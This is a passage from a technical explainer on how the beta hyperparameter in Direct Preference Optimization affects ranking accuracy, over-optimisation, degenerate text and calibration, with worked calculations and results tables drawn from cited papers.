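Neither number depends on which response the policy itself makes more probable. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response $e^{30}$ times as probable as the chosen one. At a beta of 1, raising Delta from 0 to 5 nats cuts the loss on that pair from 0.69 to 0.007, and the pair counts as a correct prediction. But the policy still makes the rejected response $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as probable as the chosen one. Policy ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability, counts this pair as wrong.

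### A pair that starts 30 nats the wrong way

A gap of 30 nats can come from a difference in length rather than quality. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so 30 extra tokens with a log-probability of −1 nat each lower the chosen response's total by 30 nats. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that chosen responses are usually longer.

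The policy reverses the order only once Delta exceeds 30 nats. The sigmoid weight on the pair is 0.5 at the start of training. The table gives the weight and the loss at reversal, and a rough estimate of the steps needed to get there.

| Beta | Sigmoid weight at reversal | Loss at reversal | Steps to reversal, relative to a beta of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 3.4 |
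| 0.5 | 3 × 10^−7 | 3 × 10^−7 | about 100,000 |
| 1 | 9 × 10^−14 | 9 × 10^−14 | about 1.6 × 10^11 |

The last column assumes that each step raises Delta by $k\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, with the same constant $k$ at every beta. This is roughly the situation under Adam, which cancels the prefactor. Adding up the steps gives

$$T = \frac{1}{k}\left[\Delta + \frac{e^{\beta\Delta}-1}{\beta}\right]$$

Adam also offsets some of the decline in the sigmoid, so real runs at large betas may need fewer steps than this. Even so, a developer can reverse the pair at a beta of 0.1 by training about three times as long or raising the learning rate about threefold, but at 0.5 no realistic schedule would be long enough unless updates from other pairs also move this one.

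Plain SGD keeps the factor of beta in the gradient, so a larger beta gives larger updates at first. At the same learning rate, a beta of 0.1 reverses the model's ranking of the pair in about a third as many steps as a beta of 0.01. A beta of 0.5 still takes about 2,000 times as many steps as 0.01.

More training can reverse the order only if the ideal margin is above 30 nats. By the formula for the ideal margin, this requires the share of annotators who prefer the rejected response to be below the sigmoid weight in the table. At a beta of 0.01, the ideal policy reverses the order even if 40 per cent of annotators prefer the rejected response. At 0.1, it does so only if fewer than 4.7 per cent do. If 10 per cent do, the ideal margin at 0.1 is 22 nats, so even a perfectly trained policy would favour the rejected response by 8 nats. When a dataset has only one label per pair, the ideal margin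 for each pair on its own is infinite, so the length of the run matters more.

### Why preference training rarely reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues found that most publicly available preference-tuned models had ranking accuracies below 60 per cent on common preference datasets. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B each ranked only 42 per cent of pairs correctly. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised these figures to 54 and 53 per cent, which suggests that length accounts for part of the low accuracy.

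Chen and colleagues also calculated how well each model would rank the pairs if training reached the ideal optimum, where the policy ranks a pair correctly whenever the ideal margin is larger than the reference's gap in favour of the rejected response. Across a range of betas, the median ideal accuracy was 99 per cent for both models, and the lowest was 90 per cent for Zephyr and 91 per cent for Tulu. By this estimate, a model that reached the optimum would rank almost every pair correctly, and the errors arise because training doesn't reach it. However, the estimate depends on knowing what share of annotators prefer each response, and they caution that one person's label is not evidence that all annotators would agree.

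Their explanation is that the reference models rank many pairs wrongly, even after fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and DPO seldom changes the order. If the reference model's log-probability is $c$ nats higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, the policy reverses the pair only when the loss on it falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For 30 nats at a beta of 0.1, that is a fourteenth of the starting loss. A pair that the reference already ranks correctly stays correct as long as Delta isn't negative, so the average loss can fall a long way without many reversals.

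Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild errors in the reference model can make a correction "virtually impossible". That does not hold for DPO at every beta, because at a beta of 0.01, correcting the same 30-nat error only requires the loss to fall to 0.55. The accuracies of Zephyr and Tulu were measured on finished models, so they can't show how longer training would have affected either one.

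Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied beta when training two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and the other Tulu 2. They trained on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs for three epochs. The table shows the models' validation results, in per cent.

| Beta | Mistral-7B, implicit-reward accuracy | Mistral-7B, policy ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B, implicit-reward accuracy | Tulu-2-7B, policy ranking accuracy |
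|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Implicit-reward accuracy barely depends on beta. At every setting, training raises Delta above zero on about three quarters of the pairs. Beta does affect how often Delta becomes large enough to reverse the reference model's ranking of a pair. Zephyr and Tulu 2 were both trained with a beta of 0.1. At that setting, Tulu 2's ranking accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, although its implicit rewards were correct on 77 per cent of the pairs.

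Longer training might have narrowed the difference between 0.1 and 0.01, because by the step estimate above, a 30-nat reversal is achievable at both values. Checkpoint selection may also have widened the difference. Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and a larger beta increases the loss on validation pairs the model gets wrong. A pair with a Delta of −20 nats has a loss of 2.1 at a beta of 0.1, but only 0.8 at 0.01. Validation loss can therefore start rising earlier in a run with a larger beta, which would favour a checkpoint from before the policy had moved far.

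Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the policy is near the reference, but move in opposite directions once the policy is too far from it. High ranking accuracy is therefore not a goal in itself. The Tulu model trained with a beta of 0.005 ranked 68 per cent of pairs correctly but produced degenerate text.

### Win rates at betas of 0.5 and above

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested larger values of beta in *Relative Preference Optimization*. They trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 256 test prompts with the dataset's chosen responses. Before preference training, the model won 48.24 per cent of the comparisons. Their method, RPO, also contrasts responses to different but related prompts, while KTO learns from single responses labelled as good or bad.

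| Beta | DPO win rate (per cent) | RPO win rate (per cent) | KTO win rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.26 | 78.52 | 61.13 |
| 0.5 | 64.85 | 68.36 | 65.23 |
| 0.8 | 58.59 | 63.67 | 63.28 |

DPO's gain over the starting model shrank from 24 points at a beta of 0.1 to 10 points at 0.8. With 256 prompts, the drop across the whole range is about three times its standard error, but neither of the two smaller drops is conclusive alone. The model trained at 0.8 still improved, so a large beta limited the change without preventing it. RPO's decline is harder to interpret because Yin and colleagues fixed another of its parameters, which they say should change with beta.

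By default, Yin and colleagues trained for one epoch at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and they don't report adjusting either for the larger betas. They used RMSprop, an optimizer that, like Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. The prefactor therefore had little effect, so earlier saturation is the likely cause. By the step formula, reaching a Delta of 10 nats takes about 11 times as many steps at 0.5 as at 0.1, and about 137 times as many at 0.8. Longer training or a higher learning rate could plausibly have recovered much of what was lost at 0.5, but probably little of what was lost at 0.8. To test this, they would have needed to tune the learning rate separately at each beta.

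Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) come closest to such a test in *Multi-Preference Optimization*. Their method, MPO, compares a set of preferred responses with a set of rejected ones and becomes DPO when each set contains one response. They report that larger betas push the scaled log-ratios out of the steep part of the sigmoid, which slows the updates. Training with a beta of 0.01 gave performance comparable to that of larger betas, with far fewer epochs and smaller learning rates.

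If so, more training made up for the larger beta, at least in part. But the paper describes this result only in general terms, and the settings it lists for its main experiments all use a beta of 0.01. A loss over sets may also saturate differently from DPO's loss over pairs, so the finding supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much extra training DPO would need.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in reasoning models, includes a more recent DPO sweep over three betas, one of them about 1. The researchers measured the absolute gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, then set the betas by dividing the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of these gaps by the median. If the signed gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the betas are about 0.4, 1 and 1.9.

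Dividing by the median removes the scale of the gaps, so it doesn't match beta to the strength of the preference signal, although the researchers say it does. The middle beta is 1 whether the typical gap is 3 nats or 300, and reversing a 300-nat gap at that value is hopeless. To match the size of the gaps, beta would have to fall as they grow. The researchers also chose the learning rate based on the hardware and the size of the training set, not beta, so the sweep can't show whether a policy stayed close to the reference because beta held it there or because it learned more slowly.

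*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a beta of 0.5 "very conservative" and recommends it for safety fine-tuning that must not damage a model's existing abilities. The guide presents this as a rule of thumb, without measurements.

### Higher accuracy at a beta of 3

*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay, 2026) reports better results as beta rose well above 1. The model was a small neural network trained to gather evidence for deciding whether an insurer should cover a medical procedure. At each step, the network either retrieves one of ten candidate passages from coverage documents or stops. A rule-based program then makes the decision from the retrieved passages alone. The reference model was a network trained to imitate the retrieval episodes in the dataset.

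| Beta | Training epochs | Correct decisions (per cent) | Average retrieval steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 79.5 | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 85.5 | 11.2 |
| 3.0 | 2,000 | 92.0 | 10.6 |

Sharifullin and colleagues attribute the improvement to a stronger KL constraint, which kept the policy close to a good reference. But they also trained for four times as many epochs when they raised beta, so longer training could explain some or all of the improvement. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to run a beta of 0.5 for 2,000 epochs or a beta of 3 for 500.

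The paper's other results give some support to the KL explanation. An imitation baseline made 92.0 per cent of decisions correctly but always used all 20 retrieval steps. If the run at 0.5 had stayed close to a reference like that, it should have been similarly accurate and used nearly as many steps. But it used 11.4 steps and made more mistakes, so its behaviour had clearly changed. That fits a policy that moved too freely, but it also fits one whose accuracy fell early in training and would have recovered with more epochs.

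A beta of 3 is also less extreme here than it would be for a language model. Sharifullin and colleagues applied DPO to single retrieval steps with 11 possible actions, whereas a language model's log-probability for a response is a sum over hundreds of tokens. At a beta of 3, reversing a gap of 1 nat leaves a sigmoid weight of 0.047, the same as reversing 30 nats at a beta of 0.1. The DPO loss ended at 0.35, the value it would have if Delta were only 0.29 nats on every pair. Yet the policy matched the baseline's accuracy with about half as many retrieval steps. Small changes in probability can considerably alter the behaviour of a network that chooses between a few actions.

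### Moving the reference

A large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is normally also the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues separated the two by using a stronger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, as the reference when training their Mistral model. At a beta of 10, the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.57 to 18.74, close to the reference's 20.55.

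Such a large beta can permit so much change because Delta is not zero at the start when the policy and the reference differ. It is negative on pairs where the policy separates the chosen response from the rejected one less well than the reference does. A large beta gives those pairs a sigmoid weight close to 1, and pairs with a clearly positive Delta almost none. Training therefore pulls the policy towards the reference's preferences and slows down once the policy matches them.

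If training stalls, developers can move the model further without lowering beta by making the current policy the new reference and training again. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that $N$ such rounds at a given $\beta$ have the same ideal optimum as a single round at $\beta/N$. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalisation, where $r$ is the response's reward, so $N$ rounds multiply it by $e^{Nr/\beta}$.

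The step formula gives the same equivalence for unfinished training. Each change of reference resets Delta to zero and the sigmoid weight to one half, so ten rounds at a beta of 1, each raising Delta by 3 nats, take the same total number of steps as one round at 0.1 that raises it by 30. The 30-nat reversal that was infeasible in a single round at a beta of 1 therefore becomes feasible over ten.

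*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* says that large training pipelines typically run a few rounds at a relatively high beta, collecting fresh responses from the model between rounds. It argues that this is more stable than one round at a small beta. The two approaches would be equivalent if the reward stayed the same and every round reached its optimum. Fresh responses also give the model new pairs to learn from, so any gain may not come only from changing the reference model.

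## Small beta: drift, over-optimisation and degenerate text

With a small beta, DPO can raise Delta by hundreds of nats before the gradient fades. Lowering beta often improves a model's answers at first. Below some value the answers get worse even though the training loss is still falling, and at smaller values still the model may produce degenerate text, such as endless repetition or nonsense. (Values far below these, in the dead zone, leave the model almost unchanged.)

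DPO makes these failures possible because its loss has no finite ideal margin for a pair labelled only once and doesn't constrain responses outside the pairs. Both properties hold at every beta, but a small beta lets their effects grow much larger before training ends.

### Why a single label sets no limit on the margin

A single annotator's label looks the same as unanimous agreement, which is why the ideal margin for such a pair is infinite.

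Azar and colleagues criticised DPO on these grounds and proposed IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) as a remedy. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the general objective from which they start:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from a fixed comparison distribution, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, gives the same optimum as DPO. The case against DPO then has four steps:

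1. The log-odds grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1.
2. A single label puts $p$ at exactly 1, so the chosen response has an infinite advantage in reward.
3. Ruling out the rejected response costs only a finite amount of KL divergence. If the reference splits its probability equally between two responses, the cost is 0.693 nats, or 0.07 units of reward at a beta of 0.1.
4. An infinite gain outweighs a finite cost at any beta, so the ideal policy never produces the rejected response, and changing beta makes no difference.

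The argument is valid for a single pair, but it describes the ideal optimum, which a real run may never approach. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can also keep the optimum finite. RLHF uses the same labels, but its reward model training stops while the rewards are finite, and the KL penalty then has its full effect on the policy. DPO has no separate reward-modelling stage, so the margin keeps growing until the gradient saturates or the run ends.

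IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, $\Psi(p) = p$, which can never exceed 1. Its target follows from a short calculation. Take a prompt with two responses, and let the comparison distribution pick each of them half the time. A response ties with itself, so the chosen response's average score is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}p$ and the rejected one's is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1-p)$. The difference is $p - \frac{1}{2}$, and dividing by beta gives the ideal margin:

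$$\Delta^*_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{p - \frac{1}{2}}{\beta}$$

When $p$ is 1, this equals $1/(2\beta)$, the target in IPO's squared loss. The table compares the two ideal margins at a beta of 0.1.

| Share of annotators preferring the chosen response | DPO ideal margin (nats) | IPO ideal margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 99 per cent | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 per cent | infinite | 5.0 |

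IPO's squared loss also penalises margins above the target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. According to the survey, Azar and colleagues used a synthetic bandit problem, a simple task of choosing among fixed options, to show that DPO can overfit where IPO doesn't.

### Probability that moves outside the pairs

If training subtracts 10 nats from the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair, Delta and the loss stay the same, but each response becomes about 22,000 times less probable. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must have moved to other responses.

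*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) traces over-optimisation to this lack of constraint. A preference dataset covers a tiny part of all possible responses, so many policies can have the same loss on it. In the paper's simplest example, one annotator prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared response C with either. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a policy that gives each of them a probability of one half minimises the DPO loss. But a policy that almost always produces C minimises it too, as long as it splits the remaining probability equally between A and B.

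The KL penalty in the original objective would have distinguished between these policies, because it covers everything the policy generates. In the DPO loss, the reference model appears only in the log-probabilities of the compared responses, whether beta is small or large.

Rafailov and colleagues used a toy problem to test whether training moves towards such solutions. In it, a small recurrent network chooses one of three actions at each step. They first trained the network to imitate three sequences of actions, then trained it on one preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and in the IPO and SLiC runs the sequences in the data often lost most of their probability. The trends were similar at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, though the DPO results were noisy and differed between repeated runs.

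The researchers deliberately exaggerated the problem by using a single preference. Still, the experiment shows that IPO's finite target doesn't stop probability from shifting to outputs outside the data, and that this can happen without a small beta.

### Why chosen responses lose probability

Training on a pair often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. This happens because language models compute all their probabilities from shared parameters, so lowering the probability of one response can also lower that of another. If the model had an independent score for each response, every step would raise the chosen score and lower the rejected one.

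The condition for this is easy to derive. Let $a$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and $b$ the gradient of the rejected response's. A small SGD step on the pair moves the parameters in the direction $a - b$, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } |a|^2 - a \cdot b \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } a \cdot b - |b|^2$$

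The chosen response becomes less probable when $a \cdot b$ exceeds $|a|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. For example, if $a$ has length 1, $b$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the chosen log-probability falls by 0.6 and the rejected one by 2.4, so Delta still rises by 1.8. Beta changes the size of this step but not its direction, so a small beta does not by itself cause the chosen response's probability to fall.

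A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is not always harmful. Developers usually fine-tune the reference on these responses before DPO, so the responses resemble samples from the reference. Averaged over such samples, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive, so any change to the policy tends to lower the probability of the chosen responses.

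In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less probable, then fell once their probability dropped past a certain point. Some fall in the chosen log-probability is therefore normal in DPO, and only a large fall suggests a problem.

### How a small beta prolongs the drift

The step formula for Adam in the previous section shows how much further a small beta lets the margin grow. Take a run long enough to raise Delta to 500 nats if the gradient never faded. With the fading that DPO's sigmoid produces, the formula gives these values:

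| Beta | Delta after this run (nats) | Delta after a run twice as long (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 218 | 290 |

Delta keeps growing at every beta, which agrees with the argument about single labels. But once a pair has saturated, doubling the length of training adds about $\log 2/\beta$ nats, which is 1.4 nats at a beta of 0.5 and 69 at 0.01. A larger beta therefore limits the margin in practice, even though the ideal optimum is infinite. Because the parameters are shared, a shift of 218 nats on the training pairs can also change other responses far more than a shift of 12.

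Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a small beta could also cause harm through how the model values individual tokens. In their account, the value of a partial response depends on the values of all possible next tokens, including those that never appear in the data. A small beta makes this value close to the highest next-token value, so one overestimate can dominate it.

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 1 in 10,000, and training has mistakenly given it a reward 1 unit higher than every other token's. The optimal policy for that reward would choose the token 0.03 per cent of the time at a beta of 1, 69 per cent of the time at 0.1, and almost always at 0.01. The error also raises the value of the text leading up to the token, which makes the model more likely to write that text too. The increase is 0.0002 units at a beta of 1, 0.12 at 0.1 and 0.91 at 0.01.

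In this example the mistaken reward stays fixed, whereas in DPO the implicit reward changes with the policy. Rafailov and colleagues offer the account as an interpretation of their results and don't test it separately.

### Over-optimisation in summarisation

For their main experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, using seven values of beta for each method. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which is zero for a pair once beta times Delta reaches 1. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

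For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. The runs with the loosest constraint mostly did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as the divergence kept increasing. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150, so these runs began to deteriorate soon after reaching their full learning rate. The evaluations covered only four intermediate checkpoints, so the true peaks could be somewhat earlier or later.

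The smallest model reached much higher divergences at the same settings and over-optimised almost immediately. The largest was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO also reached lower divergences than DPO at the same beta. This comparison uses a version of IPO with the loss $(\beta\Delta - 1)^2$, whose target is $1/\beta$, twice the usual one. Even so, the target at a beta of 0.1 is only 10 nats, so IPO may have done better partly because the setting was tighter rather than because the loss is better.

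The divergence at the end of training clearly depended on beta for both DPO and IPO, so the single-label argument does not mean that DPO's beta has no effect in practice. One epoch is too short for the margins to approach infinity, and they grow more slowly at a larger beta. Saturation probably explains the differences, because the learning rate was the same throughout and the optimizer, RMSprop, largely cancels the prefactor.

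With 256 posts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points. That is too large to separate neighbouring betas, but the rise and fall appeared across several model sizes and losses. To describe it, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from research on over-optimisation in RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

$R$ measures quality, approximated here by the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants unrelated to DPO's beta. $R$ peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. If $R$ is the gain over the starting model, the formula implies that the whole gain disappears once the KL divergence reaches $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

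Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit-reward accuracy had a discernible relationship with the win rate, so the decline wasn't visible in the usual training logs. Over-optimisation still occurred with a length penalty, so longer summaries can't fully explain it.

### Evidence from newer models

Pythia dates from 2023, but Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves with Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model, on HH-RLHF. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same dataset with betas of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They plotted win rate against KL divergence to compare DPO with methods that relax the penalty during training. One method, which updated the reference during training, needed more divergence than DPO and still didn't match the best results at a given divergence. This supports the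 view that more divergence doesn't always help, but they cite the earlier work for the rise and fall rather than testing for it.

Other results from the same paper suggest that an early peak isn't universal. Lee and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with an adaptive variant of DPO. When divergence grew faster, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate also rose faster.

Kruzhilov's comparison of two settings for Qwen3-4B, described earlier, is the clearest recent evidence for the decline. The settings differed in learning rate as well as beta, so the comparison shows that moving too far from the reference model harms the model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of beta.

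IPO resists over-optimisation, but it doesn't outperform DPO on every benchmark. Lee and colleagues reproduce published AlpacaEval 2 scores for models trained on UltraFeedback. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 20.3 per cent with IPO and 26.8 per cent with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 35.6 per cent with IPO and 40.3 per cent with DPO. IPO did slightly better on MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10. IPO's finite target prevents some harmful changes to the model but may also prevent useful ones.

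### From better answers to broken text

Liu and colleagues measured how close the best beta can be to a beta that breaks the model. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, in per cent, for the two 7-billion-parameter models described earlier and for Qwen2-1.5B, which they trained in the same way.

| Beta | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
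| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | – | – | degenerate |

Tulu and Mistral both scored best at betas well below 0.1. Tulu scored best at 0.02, fell below its starting score at 0.01, and produced degenerate text at 0.005. Mistral at 0.005 was about 4 points below its peak but still better than its starting model.

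The benchmark has about 800 prompts, so a score of 16 per cent has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. Mistral's scores at beta values of 0.02 and 0.01 are too close to distinguish, and Qwen's scores show no reliable trend before its output degenerates. The evidence that a small beta leads to degeneration is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact best value.

Tulu's output was degenerate at a beta of 0.005 even though Liu and colleagues had kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Early stopping based on the DPO loss therefore doesn't prevent this, because the loss is computed only on the responses in the validation pairs and can stay low even when the model's own output is degenerate.

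Degeneration can also happen at an ordinary beta if the reference model is unsuitable. Tulu trained with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference produced degenerate text at a beta of 0.1 and at both smaller values tested. At 1 and 10 the text remained usable, but the model scored lower than it had before this training.

Liu and colleagues compared each token's log-probability under the trained Mistral models and the reference model, averaged over the validation set. Most tokens became somewhat less probable, but a small number changed far more than the rest, and smaller betas produced more of these extreme changes. The penalty in DPO's derivation applies to whole responses, so it doesn't specifically prevent a few tokens from changing this much.

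Among the tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, and it lost more at smaller betas. Outputs generally became longer as beta fell. At a beta of 0.01, Mistral's answers were 75 per cent longer than before DPO.

Suppose the reference model ends its answer with a probability of 90 per cent at each natural stopping point. If training with a small beta lowers the log-probability of the end marker by 3 nats, that probability falls to 4.5 per cent, and the model would run past about 21 such points on average before stopping. With nothing useful left to add, it might repeat itself or wander off the subject.

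The token changes are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Liu and colleagues say that extreme changes only partly explain the sensitivity to beta. One could test the cause directly by restoring the end marker's original probability in a degenerate model and checking whether the text recovers.

They also trained Mistral with a loss that has no reference model. The resulting model's answers were more than three and a half times as long as the starting model's. Its best score, at a beta of 100, was 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO, so DPO still benefits from its reference model at a small beta.

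### Confident factual errors

Over-optimisation can occur without producing visibly broken text. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that models give with high confidence. They asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted a wrong answer as confident if its tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95 per cent.

In one experiment, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 was trained on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch at each of three beta values. The expected calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so zero is ideal.

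| | Confident errors | Expected calibration error | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 0.357 | 47.8 |
| Beta 0.20 | 1,595 | 0.370 | 47.4 |
| Beta 0.10 | 1,630 | 0.377 | 47.2 |
| Beta 0.05 | 1,701 | 0.389 | 46.8 |

All three measures got worse as beta fell, but only slightly. Lowering beta from 0.20 to 0.05 added 106 confident errors, or about one for every 210 questions. The model already made 1,615 such errors before this training, and slightly fewer after training at a beta of 0.20. Huang and colleagues report one run at each beta. In another table, a one-epoch DPO run with apparently the same settings as the run at 0.10 has 1,641 confident errors instead of 1,630, so differences of ten or so may be noise. The calibration error for the run at 0.10 also differs between tables, at 0.377 in one and 0.282 in another, so only comparisons within a table are informative.

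Within the range tested, the number of training epochs made a much larger difference than beta. At a beta of 0.10, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one epoch to 2,409 after eight, then fell to 2,137 after ten. Accuracy fell from 47.6 per cent after one epoch to 43.8 per cent after eight, and was lower still after ten. However, the researchers didn't repeat the long runs at other betas. Since a small beta slows saturation, the gap between betas could grow with further training.

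Huang and colleagues explain the errors with a version of the single-label argument. The DPO gradient is never zero at a finite margin, so training on a fact the model hasn't learned can keep increasing its confidence without adding any knowledge. They also state a theorem that the gap between the model's two most likely first tokens must grow without limit. That doesn't follow from the loss alone, because Delta can grow just because the rejected response becomes less probable. However, the measured gap did widen as beta fell, from 3.8 at a beta of 0.20 to 4.1 at 0.05. The gap didn't grow uncontrollably in Qwen3-8B, so the effect isn't universal.

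Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by capping the margin. In their loss, a pair contributes no gradient once beta times Delta reaches a ceiling, which is at most 3.8 and is lower for prompts on which the reference model is uncertain. At 3.8, the sigmoid weight in ordinary DPO has already fallen to 4 per cent of its starting value. Yet after eight epochs the capped model made 1,559 confident errors, 850 fewer than ordinary DPO, and kept its accuracy at 47.6 per cent. This suggests that the small gradients left on well-separated pairs can do considerable harm over a long run.

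With the cap, one-epoch runs at the three betas had between 1,591 and 1,599 confident errors. The researchers conclude that the cap makes the result independent of beta. This does not follow from the formula, because a ceiling on beta times Delta lets Delta grow four times as large at a beta of 0.05 as at 0.20.

### A penalty on rare responses

IPO and the cap limit the margin on compared pairs, but neither directly limits how much probability moves to other responses. Chi-squared preference optimisation tries to do this by adding a second penalty to the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence is

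$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z - 1)^2\big], \qquad z = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The chi-squared divergence increases far more than the KL divergence when a policy favours responses that are very unlikely under the reference. Suppose a nonsensical response has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference and 1 per cent under the policy. That response adds only 0.23 nats to the KL divergence, but about 100 million to the chi-squared divergence.

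If the penalty is beta times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence, the ideal policy satisfies

$$z + \log z = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. With the KL penalty alone, the left side would be just $\log z$. The same substitution that gives the DPO loss then gives a new loss, with $z + \log z$ in place of $\log z$ for each response.

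If the rewards for a prompt differ by at most $R$, the KL penalty alone allows the ideal policy to multiply a response's reference probability by up to $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding the extra term lowers this limit to $1 + R/\beta$. For an $R$ of 1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to 11 at a beta of 0.1, and from about $10^{43}$ to 101 at a beta of 0.01. With the extra term, a response with a probability of one in a million under the reference stays rare even at the smaller beta.

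This also limits the damage from errors in the learned reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of that reward on responses from the reference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference, so penalising this divergence limits how much the policy can magnify the errors. With a suitable beta, the true reward of the resulting policy falls short of any rival policy's by at most $3\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\text{rival}}}$, where $\chi^2_{\text{rival}}$ is the rival's divergence from the reference. The resulting policy can therefore compete with a good policy if the reference covers the good policy's responses reasonably well, even if the data doesn't cover every bad response that training might otherwise favour.

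The guarantee applies to the optimum of the new objective, which a finite training run may not reach. It also requires the learned reward to be accurate on the reference model's typical responses, including those outside the training pairs. A suitable beta depends on the size of an error that developers can't observe directly.

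## Small beta and the loss of variety in responses

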